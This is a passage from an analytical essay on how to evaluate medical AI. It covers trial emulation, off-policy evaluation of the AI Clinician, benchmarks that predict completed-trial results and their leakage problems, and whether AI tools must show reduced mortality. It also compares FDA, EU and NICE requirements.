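The row on follow-up prevents a common mistake. Imagine 1,000 alerts where responding has no effect on survival. Twenty patients die within three hours, before anyone reaches them. Staff respond in time to half of the other 980, and 10% of each half die later. A simple comparison finds that 10% of patients died after a prompt response (49 of 490) and 13.5% died without one (69 of 510). The response seems to save lives only because the 20 patients who died before they could receive it are all counted in the group without one.

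In an emulation, researchers count the 20 early deaths in both groups, because each of those patients could still have belonged to either group when they died. To do this, they make two copies of every patient, one for each treatment, and drop a copy once the patient's care no longer matches the treatment assigned to it. They then weight the remaining copies to make up for those they dropped. This gives the correct mortality of 11.8% in both groups.

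A protocol can't supply missing information, though. Suppose again that responding makes no difference, but that 10% of patients die on quiet shifts and 20% on busy ones. Staff respond promptly to 80% of alerts on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones. With 1,000 alerts on each kind of shift, 13.3% of patients die after a prompt response and 17.5% die without one. That gap is bigger than the one in the TREWS study, and researchers could remove it only if they knew how busy each shift had been.

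A trial emulation depends on three assumptions. The records must contain everything important that influenced both treatment and survival. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving either treatment. And "a response" must mean much the same thing each time, which isn't true if some nurses gave antibiotics and others merely clicked on the alert.

Even a perfect emulation of this trial would not show how many lives TREWS saves, because every patient in it had an alert. Doctors might have treated many of them just as quickly without one. To estimate the software's effect, researchers would need similar hospitals that did not use it, as in the Kaiser study.

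Later writers have not always kept this distinction. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a trial that showed reduced mortality, but it was a cohort study, as *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, correctly states. Of the 11 studies of sepsis alerts in that review, only three measured what happened to patients or their care. Only one of the three was randomized, and it tested a different alert, in Thailand.

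### Off-policy evaluation

A model that nobody has used yet has no log of alerts and responses to study. But if it recommends treatments, researchers can find past patients whose doctors gave the treatment it would have recommended, and weight those patients to represent the whole group. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation, because a policy is a rule for choosing treatments and the data come from doctors who were following a different policy from the model's.

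> Estimated death rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here n is the number of patients, and dᵢ is 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the model would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it for such a patient. If a patient's treatment involved several decisions, researchers multiply the decisions' ratios. If the model gives one firm recommendation for each patient, that treatment has a probability of 1 and any other has 0, so patients who received something else have a weight of 0.

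In the first example of this section, the model recommends the drug for everyone. Doctors gave it to 80% of severely ill patients, so each severely ill patient who got it counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 patients. They gave it to 20% of mildly ill patients, so each mildly ill patient who got it counts as five. Among those who got the drug, 256 severely ill and 8 mildly ill patients died. The estimated death rate is therefore (1.25 × 256 + 5 × 8) / 2,000, or 18%, which is correct. But the estimate relies heavily on the 200 mildly ill patients who got the drug. If four more of them had died by chance, it would have risen by 20 deaths, to 19%.

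When an AI recommends a long series of decisions, almost no patient's treatment matches all of them. The best-known example is the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in 2018. It learned from intensive care records to recommend doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, updating its advice every four hours, or 18 times over three days. If doctors chose the recommended doses 80% of the time, only 1.8% of patients would match throughout, or about 300 in a database of 17,000. If they did so half the time, the database would probably contain no complete match.

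Omer Gottesman and colleagues, who studied this problem in sepsis, warned that an impressive estimate can come from only a few patients. They may also be unusual patients, because someone who needs little treatment is easier to match for three days than someone whose condition keeps changing. Researchers can fill the gaps with a statistical model of how patients respond to each dose, but the estimate is then only as accurate as that model.

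Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Confounding by indication could produce the same pattern. A patient dying of sepsis gets increasing doses of drugs that raise blood pressure, often more than a model would recommend, so a large mismatch may just mean the patient was very sick. Other critics, Russell Jeter and colleagues, questioned whether the doses recommended for individual patients made clinical sense.

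None of this shows that the AI Clinician's advice was bad. Off-policy evaluation works best for a single decision that doctors make differently for similar patients, such as which of two antibiotics to give first. It is much less reliable for days of continuous treatment.

### Predicting the results of completed trials

Thousands of randomized trials have already tested drugs and other treatments. Kaul and Khurshid propose using the results to test medical AI. The model would read a trial's description and predict what happened. Because the treatments were assigned at random, confounding by indication does not distort the results used to score its predictions.

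The trial of heart drugs that ended in more deaths, CAST, would make a good question:

> Doctors randomly assign 1,498 people who have had a heart attack to a drug that suppresses their extra heartbeats or to a placebo. After an average of ten months, how many more or fewer people per 1,000 have died on the drug than on the placebo?

The answer is 48 more. An answer key written by experts before the trial would probably have favoured the drugs.

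Most current tests still measure whether a model agrees with official advice rather than whether patients live. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026) turned 436 articles from the reference work BMJ Best Practice into 3,200 patient scenarios. When nine primary care physicians could see the AI's recommendations, the share of their plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. This result is useful where the guidance rests on good trials, but it can't show whether the guidance is wrong or out of date.

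Kaul and Khurshid show that an official document can make a wrong answer look right. They wrote a question about a real 28-year-old woman with repeated inflammation of the pancreas. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, because she carried a variant of the gene involved in that disease, and the inflammation went away. When Google's Gemini checked the answers against the drug's official label, it accepted the answer that the drug was "ineffective". When they also gave it the published case report, it chose the right answer. A drug label lists only approved uses, and in some fields 30–80% of prescriptions are for other uses.

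Older benchmarks built on trials have a different weakness, because they mostly test whether a model can predict a trial's commercial or statistical success. TrialBench, for example, counts a trial as a failure if it enrolled too few patients, and another benchmark infers missing results from share prices. A model could do well on these by learning which companies run trials badly.

A related problem is that a model might predict a trial's result from the disease and the type of comparison, without using any knowledge of the drug. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) tested for this with a benchmark of 9,996 comparisons from 7,207 registered trials, asking each model to predict the same results with the drug visible and with it hidden.

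| Model | Error removed, drug hidden | Error removed, drug visible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% |
| Simple model trained on past trials | 30% | 21% |

The percentages compare each model's squared error with that of always guessing the average result. Claude did best, but most of its success did not depend on seeing the drug. Seeing the drug removed 11 of the remaining 54 percentage points of error, a 20% reduction (interval 8% to 31%). The simple model did worse when it could see the drug.

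The 20% probably understates Claude's knowledge of drugs, because the rest of a trial's description gives clues. Another model, given only the descriptions with the drug hidden, correctly guessed the type of drug 45% of the time. Claude also responded sensibly when Koyun swapped the two groups, reversing its prediction in 86% of cases. But it was overconfident, as the ranges it gave as 90% certain contained the true result only 70% of the time.

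### Has the model already read the answer?

A language model may have memorized the finding that the drugs in CAST killed people. This is called leakage, which means that the answer to a test question was in the model's training data. Removing the trial's report from that data is not enough, because guidelines, textbooks and news articles also include the result.

The obvious remedy is to use trials that finished after the model's training ended. Koyun could do this for Llama 3.1 70B, with 217 comparisons, but there were no trials recent enough for Claude Sonnet 5. Showing Llama the drug reduced its error by 1% on the newer trials and by 10% on the older ones, as expected if it had memorized results. But the interval for the newer trials runs from −10% to 12%, so the difference could easily be chance.

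Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, collect predictions before anyone has published a trial's results. They run four rounds a year, with questions such as whether a new drug will do significantly better than the comparison. After each three-month window, they score only predictions about trials whose first results appeared during it. They search the web, medical databases and company announcements for results that leaked earlier. In a manual check of 50 trials, the only possible leak was a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

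Before the first live round, models from 2025 were tested on two sets of past trials. Claude Opus 4.5's training data might have included results from the winter set, but not from the summer set. The table gives scores for predicting whether a trial met its endpoint. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Winter 2025 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 58% |
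| o3-mini | 70% | 59% |

Opus probably scored lower on the summer questions because they were harder. Wang and colleagues present its decline as an illustration of possible leakage, but GPT-5's score fell almost as far, and they did not flag GPT-5 as having had access to the winter results. On the summer set, a small neural network trained on facts such as a trial's phase and size scored 68%, better than all three language models.

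That result points to a problem with asking whether a difference was statistically significant. A trial of a useful drug can miss significance because it enrolled too few patients, so a model can earn points by predicting that small trials will miss it. It is better to ask for the size of the effect, as Koyun does, and to allow for the uncertainty in each trial's result.

### From predicting trials to treating patients

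Kaul and Khurshid found few benchmarks that use patients' outcomes, so better ones would fill a gap. A model that predicts a harmful drug will save lives should not advise doctors, and this test could identify such a model before any patient is at risk.

A high score would be harder to interpret. Many trials measure a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure, so a model could score well on them and still predict deaths badly. Trials also report average effects, but a doctor may have to treat an 87-year-old with three other illnesses who would never have qualified for the trial. Kaul and Khurshid suggest using data on individual trial participants to study smaller groups, but few trials are large enough to show how the effect on deaths varies between those groups.

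The benchmark also gives the model a well-defined question, such as which of two drugs works better in a particular group of patients. On a ward, someone first has to notice that a decision is needed. A model might give the correct result of every trial and still save nobody if doctors ignored its advice or were already giving the treatments it recommended.

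## Whether AI should have to show fewer deaths

Hospitals and doctors have started using AI before trials have shown that model-guided care saves lives. According to ICT&Health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), about 65% of US hospitals have adopted AI-assisted predictive tools, but only two-thirds of those check the tools' accuracy. In a March 2026 survey of 1,700 doctors, cited in Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, 35% said they used generative AI in direct patient care.

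Two articles in Nature Medicine criticized the evidence for medical AI in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* summarizes one, a commentary by Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg, who argue that researchers mostly test accuracy on old or tightly controlled data, and that funders may reward novelty over proof of clinical benefit. They want more randomized trials, more attention to patient outcomes, and monitoring after hospitals install a tool. Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI* covers the other, in which the journal's editors wrote that evidence of value to patients, providers or health systems "remains scarce". They added that there is no clear agreement on how much evidence a claim of clinical impact needs.

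A strict answer to the editors' question would run as follows:

1. Medicine aims to improve patient outcomes.
2. Accuracy, expert approval and other substitutes do not reliably predict those outcomes.
3. Investigators can run trials that measure the outcomes.
4. Wide use of an AI tool should therefore wait until such a trial shows a benefit.

People sometimes replace "patient outcomes" with "deaths" in this argument. The two are nearly the same for a ward alert, but not for some other tools.

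### Prompts to talk about dying

Some software predicts death so that doctors can prepare patients for it. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a stepped wedge trial of such a system at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania, with 20,506 patients. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days and marked patients as high-risk if it was 10% or more. Doctors got a weekly list of upcoming visits by high-risk patients and a text message on the morning of each visit, reminding them to discuss what the patient understood about the illness and wanted from care. A weekly email also showed doctors how often they had these conversations compared with their colleagues.

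| Result | Usual care | With prompts | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation at a high-risk patient's visit | 3.4% | 13.5% | 2.62 (1.84–3.72) |
| Conversation at another patient's visit | 0.9% | 3.0% | 2.07 (1.52–2.82) |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 (0.11–0.57) |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% | 1.04 (0.54–1.98) |
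| Hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.42 (0.78–2.59) |

The last three rows cover only patients who died. The increase in conversations is convincing, but the model's flags cannot explain all of it, because conversations also became more common with patients it had not flagged. The emails covered every patient and may have caused much of the increase. The fall in late drug treatment is less certain. Only 24 patients under usual care had such treatment, and the raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.70. Adjusting for clinic and period accounts for the rest of the apparent effect.

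By the end of follow-up, 35.2% of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. Manz and colleagues did not compare deaths with and without the prompts. Finding no difference would not have meant that the prompts had failed, because a conversation about a patient's wishes does not treat the cancer, but it may let someone with two months to live decide whether to spend them on chemotherapy.

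This case shows that medical AI should not always have to reduce deaths, but it gives no reason to drop the demand for better patient outcomes. More conversations and less late chemotherapy are process measures. Manz and colleagues did not measure quality of life or distress, so their trial shows that care changed but not that patients were better off.

### Quality of life and days at home

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines the length of life with its quality. Researchers multiply each period of life by a weight, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health, so two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY. "Days alive at home" is a simpler measure that counts the days in a fixed period when a patient was alive and out of hospital. In the invented example below, the same cancer patient either continues chemotherapy or chooses comfort care.

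| Measure | Chemotherapy | Comfort care |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive | 60 | 55 |
| Days in hospital | 20 | 5 |
| Days alive at home | 40 | 50 |
| Quality weight | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quality-adjusted days | 24 | 33 |

Chemotherapy does better on survival and worse on both of the other measures. QALYs include pain and disability, but researchers normally calculate them by asking patients to fill in questionnaires, which the sickest are least able to do, and then applying values that members of the public gave to each state of health. Researchers can count days at home from hospital records and a death registry, but a day in agony at home counts as much as a good one. Neither measure records whether patients got the care they wanted, so researchers testing end-of-life prompts should also ask patients, or their families afterwards.

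Both measures can also improve even when deaths increase. Suppose a tool shortens 1,000 hospital stays by half a day each but causes one extra death. Over 90 days of follow-up, patients gain 500 days at home and lose at most 90 from the death, so the tool looks beneficial. Investigators who choose either measure as their primary outcome should still report deaths separately.

### Tools meant to save staff time

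Many hospitals use AI to write clinical notes from a recording of the doctor's conversation with the patient. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* cites studies of more than 2.5 million uses, which found that the AI saves about 20 minutes a day and reduces burnout. Because the tool is meant to relieve staff, it makes no sense to require that it reduce deaths. It should have to show that it saves time and does not harm patients.

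A note might harm a patient by listing the wrong dose, and ICT&Health describes a concern that doctors who no longer write their own notes may think differently about their patients. The right test for deaths is therefore a non-inferiority trial, but it can rule out only a fairly large increase. If one clinic patient in 1,000 dies within a month, ruling out a doubling takes about 15,700 patients per arm, which is easy for a tool with millions of uses, but ruling out a 10% increase takes about 1.6 million. Hospitals can randomize the rollout, follow deaths through a registry and check a sample of notes for dangerous errors, which would show up long before a small change in mortality.

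### When lighter evidence is enough

There is good evidence that benchmarks, at least, do not reliably predict outcomes. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that they can filter out really bad systems but cannot identify good ones. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, describes an experiment in which researchers changed exam questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". The medical reasoning stayed the same, but the accuracy of some leading models fell by more than a third. Handler also cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, which found that only 5% used real patient data.

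But some measures have an established link to outcomes. Stroke software can alert a specialist team when a brain scan shows a blocked large artery. Trials have shown that removing the clot reduces disability, and that removing it sooner works better. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* reports that such software is associated with faster reopening of the artery, though its effect on long-term mortality is not firmly established. If the software only gets the same patients to the same procedure sooner, a new trial that counted deaths would mostly repeat the earlier clot-removal trials.

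Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre in Boston, makes a different argument for requiring less evidence. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* quotes him as saying that nobody expects "a reference material" to affect patient outcomes. Hospitals do not run trials of textbooks, and a doctor who looks up a dose in OpenEvidence is using it like a textbook. For that use, checking that the doses are right seems enough.

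The comparison with a textbook fails when a model advises on a particular patient. Rodman looks up simple facts in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion, which is meant to change what the doctor does. Although doctors can reject bad advice, Handler cites several studies in which clinicians followed incorrect recommendations even though they could have spotted the error, and made worse decisions than they would have without AI. The evidence a tool needs should therefore depend on how people use it, even if its maker describes it differently.

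### Whether trials can keep up

The oncologist Vinay Prasad thinks academic medicine is too slow to study AI at all. Prasad's example is the study by Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues in which physicians rated general models above OpenEvidence. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad calls the study "already obsolete" because the researchers last tested the models in February 2026 and it appeared in June. The paper took more than six months to go from submission to publication (1 December 2025 to 12 June 2026, according to Spichak), and a trial that follows patients takes years longer.

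Prasad is right that a ranking of products goes out of date quickly. But a trial can test, for example, whether doctors who see advice before prescribing make changes that keep patients alive, and that result should last longer. A new model may give better advice, but the advice still has to reach a busy doctor at the right moment. Investigators can also use trial designs that allow for updates, and they could post results immediately instead of waiting for a journal. Handler concedes that newer models have overtaken many of those in the 2025 studies, but the report Handler describes still recommends slower, more deliberate adoption and better measurement of outcomes.

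If medical AI develops so quickly that a trial of an old version no longer applies to the new one, doctors cannot rely on the old version's good record either.

A stronger objection is that deaths are rare in primary care. Requiring the Kenyan clinics to run a trial with 550,000 patients per arm would in effect ban the tool, even if it spared many patients pain or disability. Where deaths are this rare, investigators should measure a more common outcome that patients care about, such as days of illness or ability to work, and monitor deaths for signs of serious harm.

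Even among hospital patients, a trial can meet a formal requirement and still be much too small. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, propose three stages of evidence. Developers would first test a device on varied past data, then run a study of at least 500 patients in ordinary care around the time of clearance, and then an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. If 4% of patients die under usual care, a trial of 2,000 could reliably detect only a fall to about 1.9%. Few treatments halve mortality, so most useful tools would fail to show a benefit. Regulators would do better to ask for enough patients to detect a stated effect than to set a fixed minimum.

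### The cost of waiting

Even if investigators can run a good trial of a tool meant to save lives, the argument for requiring one still has a gap, because patients may die while the hospital waits for the result. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that patients can claim access to AI tools as part of their right to good care, but only to the degree that the tools significantly improve outcomes. Somebody therefore has to decide what to do while a tool's benefit is still uncertain.

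In a hypothetical example, hospitals that together admit a million adults a year are considering a new ward alert. Experts give it a 30% chance of saving six lives per 1,000 admissions, a 50% chance of making no difference, and a 20% chance of causing three extra deaths per 1,000. On average it would save 0.3 × 6 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.2 lives per 1,000, or 1,200 a year. Hospitals can learn the alert's true effect from a two-year trial, and they then keep it only if it saves lives. The table compares three policies over ten years. In the last column, the experts instead give the alert a 60% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing harm.

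| Policy | Expected lives saved, doubtful alert | Expected lives saved, promising alert |
|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere now and never test it | 12,000 | 33,000 |
| Wait two years for a trial elsewhere | 14,400 | 28,800 |
| Use it now on half the wards, chosen at random | 15,600 | 32,100 |

For the doubtful alert, waiting for the trial loses an expected 2,400 lives in the first two years but saves an expected 4,800 over the next eight, because hospitals avoid the alert if the trial shows that it does harm. If the trial took more than three years and four months, immediate use would be better. For the promising alert, immediate use is better even with a two-year trial.

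Introducing the alert through a trial works best for the doubtful alert and nearly as well as immediate use for the promising one. A trial is also practical here, because hospitals that admit a million adults a year might together have 1,000 wards, about three times as many as the trial needs.

The ten-year period favours testing. If the doubtful alert would be obsolete in four years, immediate use and the randomized rollout would each save an expected 4,800 lives, and waiting would save 3,600. Prasad's objection is strongest in this case, because a short product life leaves less time to benefit from a trial's findings. But hospitals rarely change all their screens, staffing and responses when they update a model, so some of the findings should still apply to later versions.

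The example also leaves out the nursing time that a useless alert takes up, and it assumes that nobody would notice a harmful one. Ordinary monitoring might detect a large rise in deaths, but three extra deaths per 1,000 would be hard to distinguish from the increase in a bad winter.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, who would pay for many of the trials, but the table shows that its point about patients can be correct. That point is weakest for tools whose effect is most in doubt. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside test in which the Epic sepsis model, already in wide use, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

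### What American regulators require

No general rule in the United States requires makers of medical AI to show that it reduces deaths. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device may have had little clinical testing. A device with no such predecessor can take the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need clinical evidence for premarket approval.

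Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for outcome evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices |
|---|---|
| Any | 1,357 |
| A linked, registered trial | 34 |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 |
| A linked journal publication | 12 |
| An evaluation of patient outcomes | 3 |

The "any" row counts every authorized device, whatever its evidence. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the linked trials. Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another surrogate as the primary endpoint.

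The count of three trials is probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they would have missed many that hospitals or universities ran after clearance. They acknowledge that they may have undercounted. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only about 2% of devices. But the researchers had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the count cannot show that regulators treat AI more leniently than other equipment.

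They do contrast AI with drugs, which normally need large trials before approval. But many drug trials use surrogate endpoints too. A rule that every AI tool must reduce deaths would be stricter than the rule for most drugs. The report that Handler describes calls only for AI to meet the same standards as other clinical interventions.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US law excludes certain software from device regulation if it gives recommendations to health professionals and they can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA issued new guidance on this exclusion on 6 January 2026. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a summary by the law firm Katten, says that software is probably exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands and explains its reasoning, but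 probably not if it reads scans or issues urgent directives. A model that comments on a doctor's notes could therefore be exempt, while a ward alert might not be. The exclusion depends on doctors being able to check the advice, but the studies of over-reliance suggest that they often don't check it.

General chatbots are also currently outside the FDA's remit, according to MedTech Dive. The agency has authorized more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that uses generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to regulate generative AI devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper would base risk ratings on how independently the software acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. It does not propose a separate standard of evidence for generative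 AI.

The paper also suggests a "competency" assessment modelled on the training of physicians. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* describes two parts, benchmarking and then clinical confirmation. A model's exam score isn't backed by the years of supervised work on real patients that accompany a doctor's licensing exam, so the value of the assessment depends heavily on what the FDA would accept as clinical confirmation.

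The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers talking therapy by phone with an AI voice. This approach reduces the harm from delay, but if every patient gets the tool, the data will have the same weaknesses as data from a before-and-after study. Random assignment would make the pilot a randomized rollout like the one in the example above.

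None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

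### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software partly by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions with a risk of death or irreversible harm belongs in the highest class, and its maker must normally carry out a clinical investigation. That investigation need not be randomized or count deaths. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules, still being phased in, on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Britain's device regulations, which date from 2002, also require a clinical evaluation but not proof of lower mortality. In both places, device law applies to a language model only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, regardless of what users ask it.

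The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to use, has an evidence standards framework that sorts digital tools into three tiers. Tier A tools save money or staff time without directly affecting patients' health. Tier B tools inform people or help them look after themselves, and tier C tools diagnose, treat or guide care. NICE expects the most evidence for tier C, including studies of outcomes relevant to the tool's purpose. Under that approach, a ward alert sold as a way to save lives should have evidence about deaths, while a note-taking tool would not need to reduce them. But the framework is guidance for developers and buyers, and a company can legally sell a device that doesn't meet it.
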